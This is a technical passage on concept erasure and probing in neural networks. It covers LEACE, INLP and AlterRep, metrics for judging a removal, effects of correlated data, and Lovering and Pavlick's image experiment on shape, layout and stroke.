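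An opposed pair of features can be represented by a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Both readings are right unless the two features occur together, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, this happens in about one input in 400. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network itself reads almost perfectly.

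With three or more features, the formula for pairs can understate the damage. The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues sometimes place three features in a plane at 120° to one another. Each pair has ρ = −0.5, so a linear map can remove one feature and keep either of the others, with a stretching factor of only 1.15. But it can't keep both, because their directions add up to the negative of the first, so a map that sends the first to zero also sends their sum to zero. Orthogonal removal leaves each of the others with 75% of its squared length, but they now point in opposite directions.

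In general, a linear map can remove one direction and preserve all the others only if the removed direction is not a weighted sum of the others. When features outnumber dimensions, a feature's direction is usually a weighted sum of the others.

### Opposed pairs in a small autoencoder

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta et al.) measures this kind of damage in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed 16 features into a vector of four numbers. Each feature was present independently in 10% of cases, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In 30 models, the researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions and trained only the part that reconstructs the input.

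They scored detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input containing B gets a higher B output than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For A, they measured the average squared difference between its true and reconstructed strength.

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
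| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Orthogonal removal of B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Training B's output towards zero, with the compressed vector unchanged | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE hid B but more than doubled the error on A. After LEACE, the models did worse on A than if they had ignored the input and always output A's average strength, which would have given an error of about 0.038. Error also rose on other features. The average error over all 15 features except B rose from 0.0228 to 0.0270, and A accounts for less than half of that increase.

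This outcome counts as entanglement in the removal test, and a better linear method could not change it because the models had not stored the two features fully separately. A and B point in opposite directions, so together they add only A's strength minus B's to the vector. If the other features match, an input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

In the last row of the table, A is unharmed and B's output carries almost no information, but B is still in the vector, where a linear probe detected it with an AUROC of 0.867. The model computes each output by adding a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum and setting negative results to zero. Training had made the result for B negative on almost every input. Restoring only the bias saved before this training raised detection of B from 0.504 to 0.820.

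The recovery was only partial. In a larger set of 100 models with opposed pairs, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the hidden negative results with their absolute values. This increased B's output, but the output was larger for inputs that contained only A than for inputs that contained B (AUROC 0.159), so a stronger output is not enough to show that a model has recovered a feature.

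Restoring the bias stopped working when training could also change the directions. When the compressing part learned at the same rate as the rest, B's direction shrank to about 1% of its original length, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. A linear probe did little better, at 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, and fell to 0.502 only when the researchers added a little noise to the vectors.

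Most of the shrinkage came from the other outputs. B only interferes with them, so they reconstruct their own features better when B is weak. Training those outputs alone shrank B's direction almost as much, but had no effect when the inputs never contained B.

### From toy models to large networks

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. The models in *Hidden, Not Deleted* are just as artificial, because the researchers knew every feature in advance, made the features independent and forced the opposed pair on the network. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way. The overlap formulas hold in a space of any size, but they don't show which angles a large network has learned.

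Angles between directions in wide networks typically seem to be close to 90°. Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the vectors that language models use to score possible next tokens, in four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between two of these vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, deleting one token's direction would therefore remove about 0.025% of the squared length of another token's vector on average. With 16 features in 4 dimensions, the average loss is at least 20%.

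These measurements treat tokens as features, and more abstract concepts may behave differently. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, rare features overlapped more than common ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so an angle near 90° doesn't show that a network has learned to keep two concepts apart.

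An average over all pairs is also a poor guide to related concepts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", got overlapping directions because the overlap lets one word help reconstruct the other. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the autoencoder stored the words in a vector of 200 numbers. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but came back when training penalised large weights, as language-model training often does.

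Some overlap may be useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) suggests that the days of the week might share a subspace because a model needs to represent their order. Removal tests often compare related concepts, such as a person's gender and profession, so the average overlap for unrelated tokens may make separation look easier than it is.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and reverse the change in the next layer's weights without altering what the model computes. This can change a cosine of 0.6 to 0. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) also treats overlap as dependent on how one chooses to measure lengths and angles. But two directions on the same line stay on the same line after any invertible change,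 so removing one without damaging the other is impossible in all coordinates.

### Overlapping directions and correlated data

Even when a network stores colour and shape at right angles, removing colour can damage shape if the two are correlated in the data. Suppose there are 100 pictures, made up of 45 red circles, 5 red squares, 5 blue circles and 45 blue squares. Anyone who knows the shape can guess the colour correctly in 90 of them, so erasing all information about colour must also erase some information about shape. Gender and profession were also correlated in the tests of MANCE.

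*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) quantifies the loss. The paper studies fairness, where predictions should not depend on a person's group. If a yes-or-no prediction is independent of the group, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between the predicted property's frequencies in those groups. Here the groups are the red and blue pictures, and the property is being a circle. Circles make up 90% of the red pictures and 10% of the blue ones, so the two error rates add up to at least 80%. Since there are equally many red and blue pictures, once color is removed no probe can identify shape with more than 60% accuracy, down from 100%.

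This limit applies however the network stores the pictures. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar limit in terms of information. After a perfect erasure, a representation can keep no more information than the original held beyond the erased concept. Each picture in the example carries about 1.47 bits, 1 for its colour and 0.47 for its shape once the colour is known, so at most 0.47 bits can remain after colour is removed.

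Linear erasure can avoid the loss, but only because it leaves some of the colour information behind. Suppose the network stores colour as one number (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape as another (1 for circles, −1 for squares). Their covariances with colour are 1 and 0.8, so LEACE deletes the direction (1, 0.8), leaving only shape − 0.8 × colour to be read.

| Picture | Number of pictures | Shape − 0.8 × colour |
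|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 45 | 0.2 |
| Red square | 5 | −1.8 |
| Blue circle | 5 | 1.8 |
| Blue square | 45 | −0.2 |

This quantity still carries information about colour, since guessing "red" for positive values and "blue" for negative ones is correct for about 90 of the 100 pictures. But it averages 0 for both colours, so a linear colour probe trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess. A shape probe gets every picture right, because the quantity is positive for circles and negative for squares. Judged by these two probes, the network seems to pass the removal test.

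Researchers can avoid this problem by balancing the data. With 25 pictures of each kind, shape has no covariance with colour, so LEACE deletes the colour number and leaves the shape number unchanged. If removing colour still damages shape on balanced data, the cause must be either how the network stores the two constituents or the removal method. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, for example, A and B occurred independently, and the damage came from their opposite directions.

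Unbalanced training data can itself make directions overlap, and balancing the test data does not undo this. Samanta and colleagues also trained 1,200 autoencoders that learned their own directions. When A and B occurred independently, their directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 13 of 240 runs. When the researchers prevented A and B from occurring together, which also made each slightly rarer, this happened in 116 of 240 runs.

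## How accuracy is used to judge a removal

To apply the removal test, researchers have to decide how close to chance accuracy on the target must be and how far accuracy on the remaining constituents may fall. They also have to choose a type of probe and decide whether to train it before or after the removal. These choices can change whether the same edited vectors pass the test.

Chance accuracy depends on the data. If 70 of 100 pictures are red, a probe can score 70% by always answering "red", so chance is 70%, not 50%. Measured accuracy also varies by luck. With two equally common colours, random answers usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 test pictures, and between 49% and 51% on 10,000. A colour score of 56% is therefore consistent with a complete removal with 100 test pictures but not with 10,000.

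### Accuracy far below chance

Suppose half the pictures are red and half are blue, and after the removal a colour probe gets only 10% of them right. The vectors still encode colour, because reversing the probe's answers would make 90% of them right. The edit has only reversed the relation between the encoding and the probe's answers, so the low accuracy is not a sign of an especially thorough removal. If the probe got 50% right, reversing its answers would not improve its accuracy.

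With three equally common values, chance is 33%. A probe that is always wrong still rules out one value for each picture, so a random choice between the other two is right half the time. In general, if the probe's accuracy is a, choosing at random between the two values it did not pick gives an accuracy of (1 − a)/2, which is above 1/3 whenever a is below 1/3.

The target's accuracy should therefore be neither well above nor well below chance. If any accuracy "at or below chance" were accepted, a perfect reversal of red and blue would count as a perfect removal.

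### Fixed thresholds and before-and-after differences

A fixed threshold counts a constituent as detectable if accuracy exceeds a set level, such as the 75% that Lovering and Pavlick use in their image experiment. This rule is easy to apply and to compare across networks, but it can hide damage. For example, accuracy on shape could fall from 99% to 76%, and shape would still count as detectable. A constituent that scored 74% both before and after the removal would fail the test, even though the removal did not affect it. If the target has two equally common values, a score of 70% would also count as a successful removal under a 75% threshold, although guessing would score only 50%.

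The difference in accuracy before and after removal would show the fall from 99% to 76%, but it gives equal falls the same score whatever the starting accuracy. A fall from 99% to 94% leaves the probe nearly as useful as before, while a fall from 55% to 50% leaves it no better than chance. For the target, even a large fall doesn't show that the removal was complete, since a drop from 99% to 65% leaves colour partly readable.

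One compromise is to calculate how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

(accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on shape falls from 90% to 80% and chance is 50%, accuracy above chance falls from 40 points to 30, so three quarters of it survives. This measure becomes unreliable when the original accuracy was close to chance, because the denominator is then very small.

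### Probes trained before or after the removal

Researchers train a frozen probe on the original vectors and then apply it unchanged to the edited ones, whereas they train a retrained probe on the edited vectors. The choice of probe matters for the four pictures used earlier to compare removal methods. Their original vectors were (1, 2) for the red circle, (1, 0) for the blue circle, (−1, 0) for the red square and (−1, −2) for the blue square. The best colour probe subtracts the first number from the second and classifies the picture as red if the result is positive.

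| Edit | Frozen colour probe's answers | Frozen probe's accuracy | Retrained linear probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the second number | "Red" for every picture | 50% | 100% |
| Mean projection | "Blue" for circles, "red" for squares | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE | Undecided on every picture | 50% | 50% |
| Exchange red and blue within each shape | Wrong for every picture | 0% | 100% |

The first edit removes nothing, yet the frozen probe's accuracy drops to chance. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy can therefore be mistaken for removal of the target constituent, or for damage to a remaining one, when the edit has only moved the vectors.

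A retrained probe adjusts to such moves, but it can overstate how well the remaining constituents survive for the network's purposes, because it may pick up information in a form that the network's own later layers cannot use. It also can't distinguish between methods that delete the same subspace, as Holstege and colleagues proved for unregularised linear probes. The removal test is meant to find out what a vector still contains, so a retrained probe is the better choice for it. A frozen probe shows whether the vector still works with a readout fitted to the original network.

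A nonlinear probe gives a stricter test of whether the target is gone, because it can detect traces that linear probes miss. But it gives a more lenient test of whether the other constituents survive, because it may recover a constituent, such as shape, that the edit has scrambled too much for a simple probe to read. The most demanding test would require that even a strong nonlinear probe can't detect the target and that a linear probe can still detect the rest.

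### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Accuracy measures only how often a probe is right, not how confident it is. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed measures based on the probabilities that a frozen probe assigns to each value. They define the distance δ between two lists of probabilities as half the sum of the absolute differences.

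Completeness measures how fully an intervention achieves its goal for the target. After a perfect removal, a probe should assign equal probability to each of the k possible values. If P is what the probe actually assigns and U is the equal split, then

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P, U)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the score 0 when the probe is certain of one value. Some interventions replace the value instead, for example by turning singular into plural. The goal, P*, then puts all the probability on the new value:

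completeness of a replacement = 1 − δ(P, P*)

Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for another property change:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P after, P before) / m

Here m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. It equals either the largest starting probability or 1 minus the smallest, whichever is greater. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness, C, and selectivity, S:

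reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose that after an attempt to remove colour, the colour probe still assigns 80% to red and 20% to blue. The distance from an equal split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the shape probe's probability for "circle" has fallen from 90% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.5, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability despite its perfect selectivity. Any change in the shape probe's output lowers selectivity, even a rise in the probability it assigns to the right answer.

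### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, using Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose the form of a verb. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", it should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. The target was the subject's number (singular or plural), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", when that noun is not the subject.

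Canby and colleagues trained the probes that guided the interventions on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes that judged the results on another 40%, and kept the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the grammatical numbers of the subject and the noun before the verb are correlated. In the test sentences, that noun was plural about twice as often after a plural subject as after a singular one. A subject probe could therefore learn to rely partly on the other noun. To prevent this, they trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the intervention probes, since researchers often can't eliminate it in practice.

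In BERT's final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate on the subject's grammatical number and 88.4% accurate on the other noun's. Always guessing singular would have been 81.5% accurate for the other noun, because 81.5% of those nouns in the test set were singular.

The study compared INLP and RLACE, which remove a concept, with four methods that replace its value. AlterRep starts from the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes the vector to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the part along the classifier's direction. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use a small neural probe and change each number in the vector, up to a set limit, so that the probe detects the other value. Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. The table gives final-layer results at each method's most reliable strength setting.

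| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

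The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. The best balance of completeness and selectivity in any layer came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output, where the final step uses a linear calculation to extract it. Linear validation probes gave the same ranking of methods in each layer, although INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity with these probes.

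The researchers also passed the edited final-layer vectors to BERT's output step. Before any intervention, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of cases. After AlterRep, accuracy fell almost to zero in most settings. This is again below the 50% expected by chance, because BERT was still using the subject's number, which AlterRep had reversed.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same measures to a larger model and introduced HDMI, a method that needs no probe. HDMI changes a vector in the direction that most raises the model's score for the desired next word, such as "are", relative to its score for the original one, such as "is". On the agreement sentences, in the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HDMI scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. AlterRep's selectivity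 was 0.32 in Pythia-70M, a model about a hundred times smaller, so a method's score in one network does not reliably predict its score in another.

HDMI still has some side effects. Its selectivity in Llama was only 0.47 on one grammatical task from another benchmark, CausalGym. HDMI also directly targets the choice of verb, so a changed verb is not evidence that the model normally uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues compared only methods that replace a value, so we don't know whether removal would do as badly in Llama as it did in BERT.

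### Whether a removed value corresponds to anything

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers but get different completeness scores. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to removal itself. If AlterRep changes the number of "boy" from singular to plural, the result should resemble the vector for a sentence about "boys". After INLP, the result should resemble the vector for a sentence whose subject has no number, but English has no such sentences. The validation probes were trained only on real sentences, so it is unclear what they should output for such a vector. Canby and colleagues conclude that the low scores after removal probably reflect this problem more than the flaws of any particular method.

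The completeness formula adds to the difficulty because it ignores which answer is correct. A score of 0.33 means that the probe assigned, on average, about 83% probability to one number or the other. In the example of the four pictures, a frozen colour probe labels circles "blue" and squares "red" after mean projection. If it assigns these answers high probability, completeness is close to 0, even though no probe could recover colour. After LEACE, the same probe assigns equal probability to both colours, and completeness is 1.

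The equal split is also a debatable goal when the values are not equally common. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences were singular, so a removal that left the probe with only this base rate would have a completeness of just 0.60. Canby and colleagues defend the equal split by arguing that a frozen probe should reveal what the model encodes, and that if the model does not encode number, the probe should give both values equal probability. They accept that the base rate is the right goal for a probe trained on the edited vectors. Low completeness from a frozen probe is therefore weak evidence that a removal failed, and a retrained probe would be a better check.

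Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) restricted erasure for a similar reason in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for methods that explain how concepts such as age or a symptom affect a language model's predictions. They used LEACE only on the dataset about diagnosing diseases, because a person can lack a symptom such as dizziness. The other two datasets, about job applicants and nurses, include concepts such as age and race, for which everyone has some value. On the disease data, LEACE ranked the effects of two changes correctly in 46% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the best method.

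Even for symptoms, erasing a symptom from a representation is not quite the same as representing its absence. LEACE gives patients with and without dizziness the same average vector, and it is supposed to hide "no dizziness" as well as "dizziness".

A good reply to the objection is that a removal is supposed to leave an empty slot. No picture shows a circle without a colour, just as "__ loves Mary" is not a complete sentence, so a successful removal should leave a representation that matches no complete input. The mismatch is therefore a reason to doubt frozen probes as a measuring tool, but not the idea of removal.

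The objection is stronger when researchers pass the edited vector to the network's later layers. Those layers also learned only from complete inputs, so the network's behaviour may change because the vector is unfamiliar rather than because the concept is missing. Replacing one value with another avoids this problem, but it doesn't test for an empty slot.

Some properties have a natural empty value. About 83% of the sentences that Canby and colleagues used have no extra noun of the relevant kind before the verb, so BERT has no grammatical number to encode for one. Khorasani and colleagues gave their probes a separate label for these sentences. A removal of the extra noun's number could therefore aim for vectors that resemble those from real sentences without such a noun.

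### Removing random directions as a control

Deleting anything from a network may harm it a little, so researchers need to know how much damage to expect from deleting the same amount of unrelated material. Amnesic probing, as Jin and colleagues describe it, controls for this by comparing how much worse the network performs its task after a concept is removed with INLP and after an equal number of random directions are removed.

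Removing random directions is a weak control. Removing k random directions from an m-dimensional space deletes, on average, a fraction k/m of a vector's squared length, which is about 1% for eight directions in BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Many directions that matter to the network would do more damage if removed, even if they were unrelated to the target concept. The control can show that the removed directions were more important than average, but not that they encoded only the target concept.

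Accuracy is also a noisy way to judge a removal. According to Jin and colleagues, Rozanova and colleagues found that the effects of random removals varied widely in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The directions removed for the concept were few compared with the size of the space, so their effect was hard to tell from that of random removals. So they added the opposite test, mnestic probing, in which they kept the directions that INLP would have removed, deleted the rest, and checked how well the model still performed. If it does well, those directions contain enough information for the task, even when deleting them has no clear effect because the model has other sources.

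Random removals can also help researchers decide when to stop. Jin and colleagues report that, once linear probes can no longer detect a concept after a well-aimed projection, further rounds of INLP have effects similar to those of random projections. Any damage from those extra rounds is therefore little evidence about the concept.

### When correlated labels mislead the probe

A random control can't detect a probe that has learned the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn the wrong direction even when the network stores the target separately and a linear probe could read it perfectly without using anything else.

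The reason is that many training methods tend to choose, among equally accurate boundaries, the one farthest from the nearest examples. In the invented pictures below, the first number encodes only shape and the second only colour, and red squares and blue circles have stronger colours than red circles and blue squares.

| Picture | Original vector (shape, colour) | After removing the colour probe's direction |
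|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Blue circle | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the second number gets every colour right, and its nearest examples are 1 from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also gets every colour right, but all four pictures are about 1.41 from the boundary. Training therefore favours the second probe, although using shape doesn't improve accuracy. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), makes the red circle and the blue square identical, so no probe can tell their shapes apart. Colour remains visible in the other two pictures. Under the removal test, colour and shape would look entangled, even though the network stored them in separate numbers.

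Equal numbers of each kind of picture would not prevent this, because the boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, not on how many there are of each kind. Mean projection would avoid the problem here, because the red pictures average (0, 2) and the blue ones (0, −2), so only the colour number would be deleted.

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the target concept. They ensured this by training each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept. A perfect removal should leave such a classifier's answers unchanged. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Other tests used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, and artificial data in which the concept was sentence length.

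The researchers varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the labels agreed more than 50% of the time. On the two tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

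Stopping early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the artificial data, task accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds of INLP. At that point, changing a sentence's length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, because the projection had mixed length information into the features the classifier used. Under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had been using the concept, although it had not.

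Correlation also changes what accuracy to expect after a good removal, because a probe can still guess the target from the remaining constituents. Kumar and colleagues trained networks against a probe for the target concept. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling before it reached 50%, at a level that rose with the correlation. The researchers also prove that a vector that still contains the target can give the same probe accuracy as one that does not. After training, the networks relied on the concept less in the contradiction task but still clearly used it, and their reliance did not fall significantly in the other three tasks.

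Kumar and colleagues recommend the clean-classifier test as a routine check on removal methods. Balancing the data is a simpler precaution, but the example with uneven distances shows it is not always enough.

### When a cue is unreadable but still affects the answer

A concept may still influence the network even when a retrained probe for it performs at chance. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this with image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Their datasets included Waterbirds, where the type of bird is correlated with a land or water background, and UrbanCars, where the type of car is correlated with both the surroundings and a nearby object. For each picture, they made a matching version without the cue so they could directly observe what the classifier predicts in its absence.

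They then edited the classifier's vectors at one layer and trained a new linear probe to detect the cue just before the final output. They also measured the distance between the edited prediction and the prediction for the matching picture, and divided it by the distance before the edit. A result of 0 means the two predictions are the same, and 1 means the edit brought them no closer. The table gives averages over the two datasets and two types of network.

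| Intervention | New probe's balanced accuracy on the cue (chance 50%) | Remaining distance from the cue-free prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| INLP at the cue's location | 51.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE at the cue's location | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| LEACE everywhere in the picture | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Copying the cue's location from the matching picture | 55.2% | 0.19 |

After LEACE, the probe could no longer detect the cue, but more than a quarter of the original distance from the cue-free prediction remained. Copying vectors from the matching picture left the cue slightly easier for the probe to detect but brought the prediction closer to the cue-free one. Ranking these interventions by probe accuracy would therefore have put the most effective one last.

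Wang and Lu suggest that the classifier may encode the cue's remaining influence nonlinearly, or may have already combined it with other information. The final step of these classifiers is linear, so if every water background still pushed the prediction towards "water bird" by a similar amount, the linear probe should have detected it. The remaining influence must therefore vary from picture to picture.

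Some of the 0.28 may also reflect damage from the edit. The measure includes any difference from the cue-free prediction, even one caused by the edit harming information about the bird. LEACE did cause some harm, since accuracy on pictures in which the cue agreed with the correct answer fell from 98.2% to 96.2% when LEACE was applied locally, and to 95.4% when it was applied everywhere. The result is good evidence that a cue can still affect the decision when it is unreadable, but 0.28 probably overestimates the cue's own remaining influence.

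The place and depth of the edit also matter. Wang and Lu copied vectors from the matching picture at one layer at a time, always at the cue's original location. In the early layers, this reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In 86% to 93% of cases, it later reversed no more than a fifth of the effect for at least three layers in a row, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. By then, the cue had usually affected vectors elsewhere in the picture, so an ablation that completely cleared its original location would have left much of its influence in place.

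## The image experiment on shape, layout and stroke

Lovering and Pavlick ran the first experiment built around the removal test, using pictures simple enough that they knew every constituent. When they removed one attribute from the activation vectors of five image networks, probes could generally no longer detect that attribute but could still detect the others. However, a classifier trained to name the pictures could still recognise the removed attribute, which weakens the evidence from the probes.

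### Eighteen invented classes

Each picture shows a group of rectangles, ovals or polygons in a horizontal, vertical or ring-shaped layout. The outlines, which the researchers call strokes, are either clean or fuzzy. Three shapes, three layouts and two strokes make 18 combinations, each with an invented name. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. A "blick" is the same but with rectangles. "Slup" and "surp" are ovals with clean outlines in the other two layouts.

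The training set had 1,000 pictures of each class, with the shapes in varying positions and sizes. Every combination was equally common, so shape did not predict layout. Any damage after a removal therefore can't come from correlation between attributes, which made gender and profession hard to separate in the tests of MANCE.

People find these classes hard. The researchers showed 150 online workers three examples of each class and asked them to classify new pictures. Across 1,500 answers, the majority choice matched the correct class 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Workers often confused clean outlines with fuzzy ones. The networks did much better, but Lovering and Pavlick don't think the difference matters for the test, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

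They define four functions that a system must provide and leave open how it provides them.

| Function | What it does | How the experiment implements it |
|---|---|---|
| `encode` | Turns a picture into an activation vector | One of five image networks |
| `predict` | Names the class, such as "dax" | A linear classifier |
| `has_concept` | Detects a constituent, such as "oval" | A linear probe |
| `ablate` | Removes a constituent from the vector | One step of INLP |

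Three of the five networks had already been trained on other images, and the researchers used them unchanged. One was a residual network, a common design for image recognition, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The other two, a residual network and a vision transformer, came from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. The remaining two, a residual network and a small four-layer convolutional network, were trained only on the invented classes.

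To test whether a probe had learned about layout in general or only about the layout of smooth ovals, the researchers trained the probes and the ablation on some classes and tested them on others. They call a set of classes that differ only in one attribute a slice, so dax, slup and surp form one of six layout slices. In the one-slice setting, the layout probe trains on a single slice, so all its horizontal training pictures might be daxes. In the easier setting, the probe trains on all the slices but one, which for layout means training on 15 classes and testing on the other three.

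### Testing the labels and the probes

Before removing anything, Lovering and Pavlick checked that the networks named the pictures for the right reasons. They generated 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and drew each set in all 18 combinations, so that two pictures could differ only in, say, shape. The networks named about 98% of these pictures correctly.

Lovering and Pavlick made this grounding test harder by giving each class a typical colour during training and then breaking the link in the test pictures. When 99% of the training pictures had their class's colour, the pretrained networks still got 75% of the test pictures right. When all of them did, the pretrained networks followed shape instead of colour about half the time. The networks trained from scratch did worse. Lovering and Pavlick point out that such errors don't rule out symbolic concepts, because a program with explicit symbols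 could also learn from this data that a red picture is almost certainly a dax.

The next test checks whether a constituent has the same representation wherever it occurs. We can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" only if "rabbits" means the same thing both times. Similarly, a probe that learned "vertical" from pictures of ovals should also detect it in pictures of rectangles. The probes were more than 99% accurate on the classes they were trained on. On unseen classes, they scored about 75% after training on one slice and higher after training on all but one slice.

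### Removing layout from a dax

The removal test, which Lovering and Pavlick call a test of modularity, works as follows for a dax:

1. The network turns the picture into a vector. The probes should read "horizontal", "oval" and "smooth" from it.
2. One step of INLP edits the vector to remove layout. The step targets the whole attribute, with its three values together, and not just "horizontal".
3. The probes read the edited vector. The layout probe should now do no better than guessing, while the other two should still read "oval" and "smooth".

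The result should be a representation of smooth ovals with an empty slot for their layout. The researchers repeat the procedure for shape and stroke, which gives nine checks.

| Attribute removed | Layout probe should score | Shape probe should score | Stroke probe should score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | About 33% | Above 75% | Above 75% |
| Shape | Above 75% | About 33% | Above 75% |
| Stroke | Above 75% | Above 75% | About 50% |

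The 33% and 50% figures are chance levels. The 75% figure is a pass mark that Lovering and Pavlick call arbitrary but use to have an explicit criterion.

All five networks largely passed on the unseen classes, with low accuracy for the removed attribute and high accuracy for the other two. The scores varied more in the one-slice setting, where removing one attribute sometimes damaged another. For example, "vertical" could not be removed without also harming "oval" to some extent. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that this would be a problem for Fodor's account of how concepts combine, but they call the evidence "hardly damning" and suggest the problem might disappear with enough training.

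Two reasons support the view that the one-slice damage is weak evidence of entanglement. First, one-slice probes scored only about 75% on unseen classes before any removal, close enough to the pass mark that a slight disturbance could push them below it. Second, the ablation also learned from a single slice. If it has only seen smooth ovals in three layouts, it can't have learned which directions the network needs for rectangles or fuzzy outlines, and it may partly remove those directions by accident.

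In CLIP's vision transformer, layout accuracy after the removal was slightly above chance in the one-slice setting but far below chance in the other setting. Lovering and Pavlick count anything at or below chance as a success, but accuracy far below chance is a sign that some layout information remained.

### The classifier could still tell layouts apart

In the causal test, the researchers passed the edited vector to the classifier that predicts the class. If the edit removed layout, the classifier should still distinguish a dax from a blick, which has a different shape, but should confuse a dax with a slup.

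In a talk about the experiment, *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick (2022) illustrated the ideal result with a classifier that splits its probability equally between two labels it can no longer tell apart. With three layouts, "dax", "slup" and "surp" should each get a third of the probability.

Lovering and Pavlick scored each answer separately on every attribute. If the classifier calls a dax a "slup", for example, it is wrong about the layout but right about the shape and the stroke. Removing layout should reduce accuracy on layout to 33% and keep accuracy on the other two attributes above 75%.

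Every network failed the test, because accuracy on the removed attribute stayed far above chance. This was true whether the ablation was learned from one slice or from all but one, and on both seen and unseen classes. More steps of INLP didn't help, because they also lowered accuracy on the attributes the researchers were trying to keep.

### What the failure means for the earlier pass

The classifier that passed this information on is linear. It computes a weighted sum for each of the 18 names and picks the name with the highest sum, so its choice between "dax" and "slup" depends on the difference between two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. Dax and slup differ only in layout. If the classifier can still distinguish them, some direction in the edited vector must still separate their layouts, and a linear probe trained on smooth ovals could find it.

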